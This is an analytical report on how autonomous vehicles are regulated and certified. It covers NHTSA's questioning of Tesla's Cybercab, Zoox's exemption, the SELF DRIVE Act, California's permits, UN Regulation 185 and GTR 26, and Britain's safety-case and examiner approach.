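| 108 | Turn signals that cancel when the steering wheel turns back | No steering wheel |
| 111 | Mirrors and a rear view | No mirrors |
| 126 | A warning light for the stability control | No driver to warn |
| 135 | Brakes that work "by means of a foot control" | No pedal |

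In *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, Lambert (2026) says Tesla will probably argue that rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car without one. In its order, NHTSA asks Tesla which standards it considers inapplicable. A court might accept that a rule requiring a warning light has no purpose in a Cybercab, because no driver will see the light. The defence is weaker for the brake standard, which is plainly worded. NHTSA has previously stated that a manufacturer could not certify a vehicle without a foot-operated brake. In June 2026 the agency also proposed dropping the requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive, which would be unnecessary if such vehicles were already exempt.

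Tesla might instead have certified the car with temporary controls. Some Cybercabs have a steering wheel and pedals for testing, according to Tesla's guide for emergency crews, which Primary Ignition quotes. If Tesla attached a pedal, ran the brake tests and then removed the pedal, it could say that the tested car complied. But the law also forbids manufacturers from making required safety equipment inoperative, and the order asks Tesla how removing the controls would be consistent with that rule.

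Michael Brooks, who runs the consumer group Center for Auto Safety, says the Cybercab does not comply under any reasonable interpretation. The Business Times' *Musk pushes regulatory limits with Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi service* also quotes a former senior NHTSA official who warned that the agency has not always won such disputes in court. Before the audit, Koopman predicted that Tesla might adopt a "creative interpretation" and put many cars on the road while regulators spent years resolving the matter.

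NHTSA wanted answers from Tesla by 30 September. Tesla asked for eight more weeks, got until 30 October, and replied that day. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the public version of Tesla's response is one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." NHTSA's chief counsel can reject that claim and require a fuller public version. UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety* notes that the guide for emergency crews remained public, but it does not explain how Tesla certified the brakes or mirrors.

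By early December NHTSA had announced no finding, and Tesla had kept expanding. In November it launched Cybercab rides in Dallas and invited some customers near Austin to reserve their own Cybercab for $29,990, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*. If the software failed in a privately owned Cybercab, neither the owner nor anyone else could take over.

The threat of penalties probably did not slow Tesla much. Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Edges Lower After Regulator Asks If Wheel-Less Cybercab Can Be Driven* puts the maximum fine for failing to answer fully at $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations. The $139 million is roughly 0.01% of Tesla's $1.4 trillion market value. An officer who signs a false answer faces a greater risk, up to 15 years in prison according to Primary Ignition. A recall order would also cost Tesla far more than the fine.

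### What the audit leaves out

The audit is about whether Tesla had a proper basis for its certificate. Even if NHTSA accepted all of Tesla's answers, the public would still not know whether the car can reliably detect a pedestrian at night. Tesla has claimed its software is up to ten times safer than human drivers, while former employees who trained it told Reuters that it still struggled with basic manoeuvres.

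The crashes reported so far have been mild, but the reports are limited. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* counts four crashes in the robotaxi service, all at 5 mph or less and without injuries. In one of them, a Cybercab carrying a passenger drove over a raised edge in a parking lot, crossed a sidewalk and dropped off the kerb. The other four crashes involved test cars with human drivers, and two of those caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld its written accounts of all four test-car crashes as confidential.

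Tesla also reported no injuries in 3.11 million driverless miles between January and mid-October. By the formula for rare events used for Waymo, that supports a rate below about one injury crash per million miles, compared with about 3.8 per million based on Waymo's estimate for human drivers in its own cities. This is a good result if Tesla's figures are complete, but its driverless cars keep to slow streets. The Cybercab joined the service only in September, so the Model Y presumably drove most of those miles. The total also excludes miles driven with a safety monitor on board.

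### The Zoox exemption

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, tried self-certification first. Its vehicle has two benches facing each other and no driving controls. NHTSA began investigating in 2022 after Zoox certified the vehicle, and Zoox eventually withdrew the certification. In August 2025 the agency let Zoox demonstrate the vehicles on public roads but did not allow it to keep any fares.

 

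That month Zoox also applied for a commercial exemption under Part 555, the procedure for vehicles that do not meet every standard. NHTSA (2026) invited public comments on the application and on what conditions to attach. It granted the exemption at the end of July 2026, about 11 months after Zoox applied. According to NHTSA's *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*, the exemption covers parts of eight standards, including the ones on brakes and mirrors. Zoox had to show that its vehicle was at least as safe overall as one that complied with the standards.

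The exemption lasts two years and allows up to 2,500 vehicles a year. According to The Straits Times' *Amazon’s Zoox wins first US approval for paid robotaxis without human controls*, it also bars Zoox from selling the vehicles to the public and requires the company to keep its remote operators in the United States, publish maps of where it operates, and report crashes and inappropriate stops. NHTSA can withdraw the exemption if it sees major safety problems. The agency also issues Operational Authorizations, which set what the driving system may do and can expand as the technology improves.

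Tesla's estimated 1,000 Cybercabs would have fallen within the same cap of 2,500 a year. But Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026) reports that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wants to build millions, and building one million under that cap would take 400 years.

The exemption gave NHTSA power over how Zoox's vehicle drives, but only because Zoox left out the pedals and mirrors. NHTSA has no such power over a Waymo car before a defect appears. The agency is now rewriting the equipment standards so that driverless vehicles can comply without pedals or mirrors, and it expects that individual exemptions may then become unnecessary. Unless something replaces the exemption's conditions, NHTSA will lose its best means of supervising a new robotaxi before large numbers are on the road.

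### Who would write, see and check the safety case

Several measures could fill that gap. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Measure | Who writes the safety argument | Who sees it | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing federal law | Nobody has to | NHTSA, if it investigates | Nobody before launch | In force |
| Zoox exemption | Zoox | NHTSA, and the public in part | NHTSA, before commercial launch | Runs to 31 July 2028 |
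| SELF DRIVE Act, as introduced | The manufacturer | NHTSA, on request | Nobody has to | Not law |
| California's rules | The manufacturer | The state DMV | The DMV, when it decides on a permit | Adopted in April 2026 |
| Federal competence standards | Not needed for a pass/fail test | Not applicable | The manufacturer, with NHTSA checking later | In development |

### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representative Bob Latta introduced the *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) in February 2026. The bill would bar companies from selling an ADS without a safety case to support their conclusion that the system does not present an unreasonable risk. The company would have to describe the operational design domain (ODD), its hazard analyses and the criteria it used to judge performance. It would also have to explain how the vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD, responds to school buses and emergency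 vehicles, and obeys local traffic law.

The bill would give NHTSA until September 2027 to issue a standard requiring a safety case for each version of the ADS. Covering each version matters because a software update introduced Waymo's school bus fault. The bill would also make companies report their mileage every quarter for five years, so researchers could calculate crash rates for companies other than Waymo.

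The Center for Auto Safety objects that companies would not routinely have to submit their safety cases. NHTSA would have to request each one, and the response could come after the system is in use. In the Cybercab audit, Tesla's answers arrived 57 days after it began charging for rides. A company could also write much of its safety case after the request, to justify a system already on the road.

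A defender of the bill could reply that NHTSA lacks the staff to read every safety case, and that safety cases do not protect anyone if they go unread, as the Nimrod case showed. But submission would be useful even without a full review, because it would create a dated record of the manufacturer's argument and let NHTSA closely examine a random sample.

A more basic difficulty is that the bill lets NHTSA set "objective content requirements" for a safety case, which could become a list of required chapters. The bill does not require an independent assessor to judge the quality of those chapters.

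The bill would also bar states from prohibiting the sale or introduction of an ADS once the manufacturer had developed a safety case, even if no official had read it. States would keep their powers over traffic law, vehicle registration and insurance. The bill does not mention operating permits like California's, and manufacturers would probably argue that refusing one amounts to a prohibition.

Under the bill, federal standards could no longer require pedals or other manual controls in a vehicle built only for driverless use, such as the Cybercab, provided that passengers could order it to stop safely and then get out.

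### California's permits

California's new rules require companies to present a structured safety case before the DMV grants a permit and to complete a minimum number of test miles at each stage. They also set standards for remote staff. This is a large change from the earlier rules, under which Cruise itself certified that it was satisfied with its cars.

The DMV's April 2025 draft set the minimum at 50,000 miles per stage for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. These distances can expose a very poor system, but they are far too short to measure injury rates. At the human rate of 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, a car would have about an 83% chance of completing 50,000 miles without one. A car with five times that crash rate would still have a 39% chance. The safety case therefore must provide most of the assurance, and its value depends on how well the DMV's staff can challenge it.

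The permits affect what companies do. Tesla runs driverless Cybercabs in Texas, but every car in its California service has a human safety driver, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California*. On 3 December, California's Public Utilities Commission also rejected Tesla's argument that its operating areas were trade secrets and required robotaxi companies to make some basic details public.

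A permit also lets the state act quickly. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways after its cars entered active construction zones. Waymo suspended freeway trips across the country and filed two recalls. Austin's school district had no such power over Waymo a year earlier.

### Federal competence tests

The US Department of Transportation has asked Congress to make safety management systems (SMS) mandatory and is developing national standards of driving competence. NHTSA describes these standards as the first in the world that could meet the law's strict requirement for objectivity. Reason's *The Trump Administration Just Named a Front-Runner in the Robotaxi Race* (2026) reports that NHTSA will fund a $5 million consortium, run by an affiliate of SAE, to gather data and recommend standards. Jonathan Morrison, who heads NHTSA, expects the first standards before the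 Trump administration ends in January 2029.

A test of this kind might move a child-sized dummy out from behind a parked van as the car approaches at 25 mph, and require the car to avoid it in 19 out of 20 runs. Manufacturers would still certify their own results, but NHTSA could buy a car and repeat the test without relying on the company's account of its evidence. However, engineers would know the test in advance and could tune the software to pass it. A fixed set of tests would also miss unusual combinations of events, such as the one in the Cruise crash.

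Reason warns that the standards could favour Zoox, because NHTSA has tied its oversight to the progress of Zoox's technology. That risk seems real while Zoox is the only company with a commercial exemption, but a car with a different design should be able to pass a test of what it does more easily than it could meet a rule about its parts.

Requiring a safety management system (SMS) would cover problems that no track test can, such as a company ignoring its own staff's warnings. But the Lac-Mégantic derailment happened even though the railway had a mandatory SMS, so the effect would depend on whether NHTSA inspected how companies used theirs.

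### Fast correction and public risk

The foot-brake rule is a good argument against detailed approval in advance, because it predates robotaxis and now obstructs designs that may be safe. Detailed rules for driving software written ten years ago might have done more damage. Self-certification lets a company launch a better design immediately, and software recalls can be very quick. In July 2026 Morrison wrote to developers about driverless cars obstructing emergency crews, and Zoox then recalled all 105 of its vehicles to improve how they detected heavy smoke.

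The weakness is that a recall starts only after someone notices the defect, and noticing it may have taken two years at Cruise. Pedestrians have not agreed to help find these defects, and they get none of the profit.

This weakness becomes more serious as fleets grow. Suppose a software fault injures one person per 5 million miles, each car drives 100 miles a day, and the company needs eight weeks after the first injury to find and install a fix.

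- With 1,000 cars, the first injury comes after about 50 days, and about one more person is hurt before the fix.
- With 100,000 cars, the first injury comes within a day, and about 112 more people are hurt before the fix.

The fault shows up sooner in the larger fleet, but engineers do not fix it a hundred times faster. Recalls are therefore a more reasonable safeguard for a small fleet than for the millions of Cybercabs that Musk wants. The exemption's cap of 2,500 vehicles a year is crude, but it limits how many people a hidden fault can hurt while NHTSA learns how the system drives.

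## The UN regulations on automated driving adopted in June 2026

Tesla did not need approval of how the Cybercab drives before it began charging for rides, but countries that use type approval have to decide what evidence to require before a driverless vehicle goes on sale. On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved two texts on this question: UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

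The texts make similar demands of manufacturers. They differ in how much they settle about who checks the results.

### What the manufacturer has to supply

A manufacturer must supply five kinds of evidence about its automated driving system (ADS). Under Regulation 185, a national approval authority examines this evidence, and can delegate much of the work to a testing organisation it designates, called a technical service.

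| Evidence | What the manufacturer supplies | What the examiner does | If it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management system (SMS) | Its processes for finding hazards, controlling changes and training staff | Audits them | No certificate for the SMS, so no vehicle approval |
| Safety case | Claims, arguments and evidence that the ADS is free of unreasonable risk | Assesses the argument | Refusal, unless the company improves the system or narrows where it operates |
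| Simulation | Results, with the scope and limits of each simulator | Judges whether the simulator is credible | The results cannot support the safety case |
| Track and road tests | Its own results | Runs confirmatory tests | The company explains any collision and fixes its part in it before approval |
| Monitoring in service | Reports of serious occurrences, and recorded data | Reviews the reports | Corrective action, and in the end possible loss of approval |

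Each kind of evidence makes up for a weakness in another. Simulation can cover thousands of situations, but only track tests can show that the simulator is realistic. Neither covers situations the engineers did not anticipate, so the company also has to monitor its cars in service.

### A pedestrian behind a parked van

A hypothetical company wants approval for a driverless car on city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h. One hazard is a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van.

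The auditors of the SMS would ask how the company found this hazard, who is responsible for it and what happens when an employee reports a close call. How strict they are may depend on a guidance document that the drafters are still finishing. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that catalogues UN vehicle papers, lists a July 2026 proposal to delete the expectation that companies actively develop competence through structured training. Auditors would check instead that training plans exist and are maintained. Another proposal, with the stated aim of streamlining the text, changed a reference to "effective communication channels" so that it covered only whether the channels exist. An auditor following that wording could have given the Lac-Mégantic railway credit for its safety telephone line, which nobody used.

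In its safety case, the company claims that the car handles hidden pedestrians at least as well as a competent and careful driver. The company must also show that it has covered the relevant situations. Draft guidance, also catalogued by GlobalAutoRegs, suggests judging coverage by the operating environment, driving skills, type of scenario and rules of the road. It cautions that none of these is enough alone.

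The company then simulates 20,000 encounters, varying the pedestrian's height and walking speed, the light and the weather. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a late amendment that requires manufacturers to document what each simulator covers and identify its limitations. To find those limitations, the company repeats 40 of the encounters on a track, with a dummy as the pedestrian. On dry asphalt the real car stops within 0.3 metres of where the simulated car did, but on a wet surface it needs 2 metres more than the simulation predicted. The company therefore cannot use the simulated results for wet roads until it corrects the model.

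This comparison could miss a subtler error. Suppose the simulator reports a whole pedestrian to the driving software as soon as any part of the body is visible, whereas real sensors first detect only a shoulder. If the software needs an extra 0.3 seconds to recognise a partly hidden person, a car travelling at 40 km/h covers another 3.3 metres before it brakes. Track tests would reveal this delay only if the dummy came out from behind a real van.

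Examiners choose their confirmatory tests partly from the claims in the safety case, and they may test inside the operational design domain (ODD), at its edge or outside it. The draft guidance says they may also test in simulation. If they used the company's simulator, they would repeat its mistake about the shoulder, so they should test a hazard this serious physically. If the car hit the dummy, the company would have to find the root cause and show that it had dealt with its part in the collision before approval.

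After launch, the company must report critical and significant occurrences, and every car must carry a data recorder, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. A collision with a pedestrian is an obvious candidate for reporting. A series of stops a metre short of pedestrians would suggest that the fleet drives too fast past parked vans, even if nobody was hurt.

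Safety performance indicators (SPIs) could detect that pattern. In October 2026 the European Commission presented a test of two indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both scores are good, but the distance to the vehicle ahead gives little information about a pedestrian coming from the side.

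The reporting rules also have gaps. After a failure or a collision, the car should reach a "mitigated risk condition". This is a more modest term than "minimal risk condition", which the industry used when Cruise's robotaxi pulled over. The engineering body SAE pointed out in an April 2026 paper, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), that companies need not report when a car reaches this condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way there. A near miss during a pull-over like Cruise's might therefore go unreported.

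Under a further guidance proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a company would analyse every occurrence but could close it without carrying out every corrective action it had identified. Some fixes cost more than they are worth or create new hazards. The authority should still ask the company why it left any out, since Transport Canada's auditors used to close their findings once a railway had sent in an acceptable plan.

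### The competent and careful driver

Regulation 185 requires an ADS to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful" human driver. This is a stricter benchmark than the average human driver, with whom Waymo compares its cars. The concept is general, so the manufacturer has to turn it into testable criteria.

Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a company can build a reference driver, a mathematical model of how quickly a good driver reacts and how hard they brake, and compare the ADS with it. The company can also assess the ADS's behaviour much as a driving examiner would. It may combine the two approaches, and the guidance does not presume that any approach is better.

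For the parked van, suppose the reference driver takes 1.2 seconds to begin braking and the ADS takes 0.5 seconds. Both then brake at 7 metres per second squared. If the pedestrian appears 12 metres ahead of the ADS at 40 km/h:

- distance before braking: 11.1 m/s × 0.5 s = 5.6 m
- distance left for braking: 6.4 m
- speed at impact: √(11.1² − 2 × 7 × 6.4) = 5.8 m/s, or 21 km/h

The same calculation gives the speed at impact in the other cases.

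| Pedestrian appears | Driver from 50 km/h | ADS from 50 km/h | Driver from 30 km/h | ADS from 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 m ahead | 50 km/h | 29 km/h | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 12 m ahead | 50 km/h | 40 km/h | 23 km/h | 21 km/h |
| 8 m ahead | 50 km/h | 48 km/h | 30 km/h | 34 km/h |

The result depends on the starting speed the company chooses. If the ADS and the human driver both start at 50 km/h, the ADS does better at every distance and appears to pass. But a careful driver would slow down beside a row of parked vans, perhaps to 30 km/h, and the ADS at 50 km/h does much worse than that driver. Waymo's comparison after the Santa Monica collision had the same problem, because it assumed that an attentive human would have been driving at the car's speed.

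Slowed to 40 km/h, the ADS does as well as the careful driver at 16 metres, slightly better at 12 and slightly worse at 8. The benchmark has no rule on whether a gain at one distance can offset a loss at another. The company could weight each distance by how often pedestrians appear there, if it had the data. Or it could slow the ADS to 30 km/h. The ADS would then do better than the careful driver whenever a collision was avoidable or braking could reduce the impact speed, but trips would be slower.

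The benchmark is also little help with problems that human drivers never have. A careful driver does not depend on remote assistance, so there is no human standard for what a car should do when the connection fails. Britain has suggested that the drafters consider requirements for that case. Familiar situations can also be hard to define. In May 2026 the group Sentient Futures proposed including animals among "other road users", and some experts asked whether an ADS would then have to respond to insects, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*. The experts postponed the question, although the regulation already lists animal behaviours that matter for driving.

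### Why the drafters did not rely on fixed tests

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule on automated lane keeping, includes fixed requirements that an engineer can check by measurement. The version on Lexploria sets minimum following distances for speeds up to 60 km/h. At 50 km/h, for example, the car must stay at least 20.8 metres behind the vehicle ahead. Where the regulation gives no figure, it too relies on what a competent and careful driver could do.

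Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, trucks and small four-wheeled vehicles, on any kind of road their makers choose. A set of tests for all these vehicles and roads would be enormous and still leave gaps. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the drafters made the safety case central rather than prescribing a single performance metric.

A target crash rate would remove the need to list scenarios, but an authority could not check before launch whether a vehicle met it. Britain's Department for Transport rejected a numerical target in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), partly because trials would be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also noted that crash statistics become available only after a vehicle is approved for the road, and that police data are unreliable in some places.

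These are good reasons not to rely on fixed tests alone, but they do not rule out having some. A short list of situations that every city vehicle must handle, including a child behind a parked van, would let examiners fail a car that mishandled one of them without first having to show that its safety case is flawed.

### One text with an examiner and one without

Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise one another's approvals, so it needs an authority to grant them. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that countries can join whether they use type approval or self-certification. The drafters of GTR 26 therefore had to describe the evidence without assuming a public authority would examine it. One of the last amendments to GTR 26 replaced "approval authority or its designated technical service" with "assessment".

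Under GTR 26, a country could have a government examiner assess the safety case, require an outside firm to do it, or let the manufacturer certify that it has done the work. In the last case, the manufacturer might write the same documents as it would for Regulation 185, but nobody outside the company would have to read them before launch.

GTR 26 also places weaker obligations on countries. NHTSA explained in January 2026 that each party should start a process to bring all or part of a GTR into its own rules. A party that decides it cannot do so sends a written explanation.

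Mutual recognition under Regulation 185 lets a manufacturer have one thorough examination instead of many hurried ones, but other countries then depend on the authority that carried it out. When Switzerland asked in January 2026 whether the regulation's rules on authorities' competence also applied to those receiving another country's approval, Britain's representative replied that they applied only to the authority granting it, according to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs. A company could therefore seek approval from a lenient authority, and the receiving country might lack the specialists to notice. National traffic law still applies, so vehicle approval alone does not entitle a company to run a robotaxi service.

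### Countries that have begun to adopt the rules

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it takes effect six months later, around the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of the parties object. A country may accept the regulation but delay applying it.

China has moved fastest to set substantive requirements, publishing a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on the same day as the UN notification. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. China led the drafting of the core of GTR 26, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026), and the ministry said that its own standards would add more detailed technical requirements to that text.

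The European Union already had similar rules for fully automated vehicles. The recitals of its 2022 regulation (on EUR-Lex) refer to a safety management system, traffic scenarios and criteria for judging simulation results. Australia belongs to the 1958 agreement but, unusually, does not issue type approvals. It is working on its own framework.

In the United States, NHTSA has so far chosen voluntary guidance. On 31 July 2026 it asked for comments on possible chapters, including ones on safety management, safety cases, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash. The comment period closes a year later, and the guidance will not require anyone to submit a safety case.

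### Britain's extra layers

Britain plans to use Regulation 185 for type approval and then add checks under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. The Secretary of State for Transport must authorise each vehicle after deciding that it can drive itself safely and legally on British roads. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. If nobody on board is responsible for the journey, a licensed operator must oversee it and deal with any problems.

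The two companies divide the duties of a taxi driver, with one responsible for the driving and the other for matters such as breakdowns. This makes accountability clearer than it was at Cruise, where police had no driver to cite. The Act also makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. A regulator will monitor the vehicles in use and can impose penalties, separate investigators will look into incidents, and the minister must report on the fleet's safety every year.

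In June 2026 the Department for Transport published ten draft principles for deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. They include obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, adapting to the road and weather, and dealing safely with emergency services. Like the UN, the department used a careful and competent driver as the standard. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that machines could meet this one. The department replied, reasonably, that nobody had defined a measurable higher standard and that stricter British rules could delay safer cars.

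Its most promising idea is to test driving behaviour. Two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have adapted the examiners' framework for automated vehicles, at first for commercial pilot schemes. The Dutch approval authority is considering a benchmark for lane-keeping systems based on drivers good enough to enter training as driving examiners. An examiner could mark a car down for passing parked vans at 50 km/h even if no pedestrian appeared, a fault that a collision model would miss if it took the car's speed as given.

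However, an examiner in a car for an hour will see very few rare events, so a driving test can supplement the safety case but not replace it. A human who passes also has a lifetime of general knowledge, such as what a ball rolling into the road may mean, so passing is weaker evidence that a machine can cope with situations the test did not include.

Under one of the draft principles, companies that compare their vehicles with human drivers should use data from comparable places that sufficiently represents sober, attentive and law-abiding British drivers. This would stop a company from relying only on crash rates in Phoenix. The principle may be difficult to satisfy because no good crash rate exists for British drivers of this kind. A company will probably have to rely on a reference driver instead, which requires choices about speed and reaction time.

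In June 2026 Britain had no large deployments, and the department had yet to consult on the details of authorisation. The government had said in 2025 that it expected to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027, with pilots before then.

London will have more say than San Francisco had over Cruise. The Act created permits for automated passenger services, and the minister needs the local licensing authority's consent to grant one for a service that resembles a taxi or minicab. In London that authority is Transport for London, the mayor's transport agency, which can raise local problems such as blocked bus lanes before a service begins. It will need enough evidence to use that power well, because a national finding that the car is safe may not cover, for instance, how often it stops in front of a fire engine.

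### Examiners, secrecy and vague criteria

The biggest practical risk is that authorities will not have enough skilled examiners. Suppose a safety case has 1,000 claims and each takes four hours to assess properly. That is 4,000 hours, or about two and a half years of work for one person. If the manufacturer updates its software every two months and each update affects a tenth of the claims, the authority needs another 2,400 hours a year. Ten manufacturers would keep about 15 specialists busy with updates alone. Authorities without enough examiners will be under strong pressure to check only that the right documents exist.

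New kinds of software will make the work harder. Some developers use a single AI model for the whole driving task, from recognising pedestrians to deciding when to brake. Japan warned the drafters in October 2026 that such models make it difficult to reproduce a failure or find its root cause. Yet examiners are supposed to get a root cause after a collision in testing. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, partly to avoid a new approval for every model update. That would save time, but an update caused Waymo's school bus fault even though the company's safety processes had impressed its auditors.

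Splitting the work between companies could also hide problems. British officials have examined whether a supplier could get an ADS approved separately and then sell it to several car makers, which would avoid repeating the audit. But the officials recognised that the supplier might withhold information from the car maker, and that legal responsibility could be unclear. Somebody also has to assess the software and the car together, because whether the software can stop the car in time depends on the brakes and the position of the sensors.

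The public will see even less than the examiners. Manufacturers can fairly object to publishing source code or detailed designs, and they may report problems more frankly in private. But a company could publish the assumptions behind its main claims without revealing much. For the parked van, outsiders would need only the reference driver's reaction time and braking, the corresponding figures for the ADS, and the speeds at which each passes parked vehicles. They could then work out the table and dispute the assumptions.

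Vague criteria make both problems worse, because an examiner needs clear grounds to refuse approval. A British paper in September 2026 identified requirements in Regulation 185 with no matching assessment provisions, and vice versa. The drafters also removed references to statistical methods from their guidance on how many tests of a human takeover are "sufficient". The guidance should be ready for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is due to take effect, so the first applicants may apply before it is final.

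Some flexibility is sensible while the technology is changing, and the drafters have planned for revisions. A new working group starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to propose amendments. A separate workshop on putting the rules into practice will run until November 2028. It could give several approval authorities the same anonymised safety case, with a few serious flaws planted in it, and compare their decisions. If one authority approved what another refused, countries would have reason to tighten the criteria before relying on each other's approvals.
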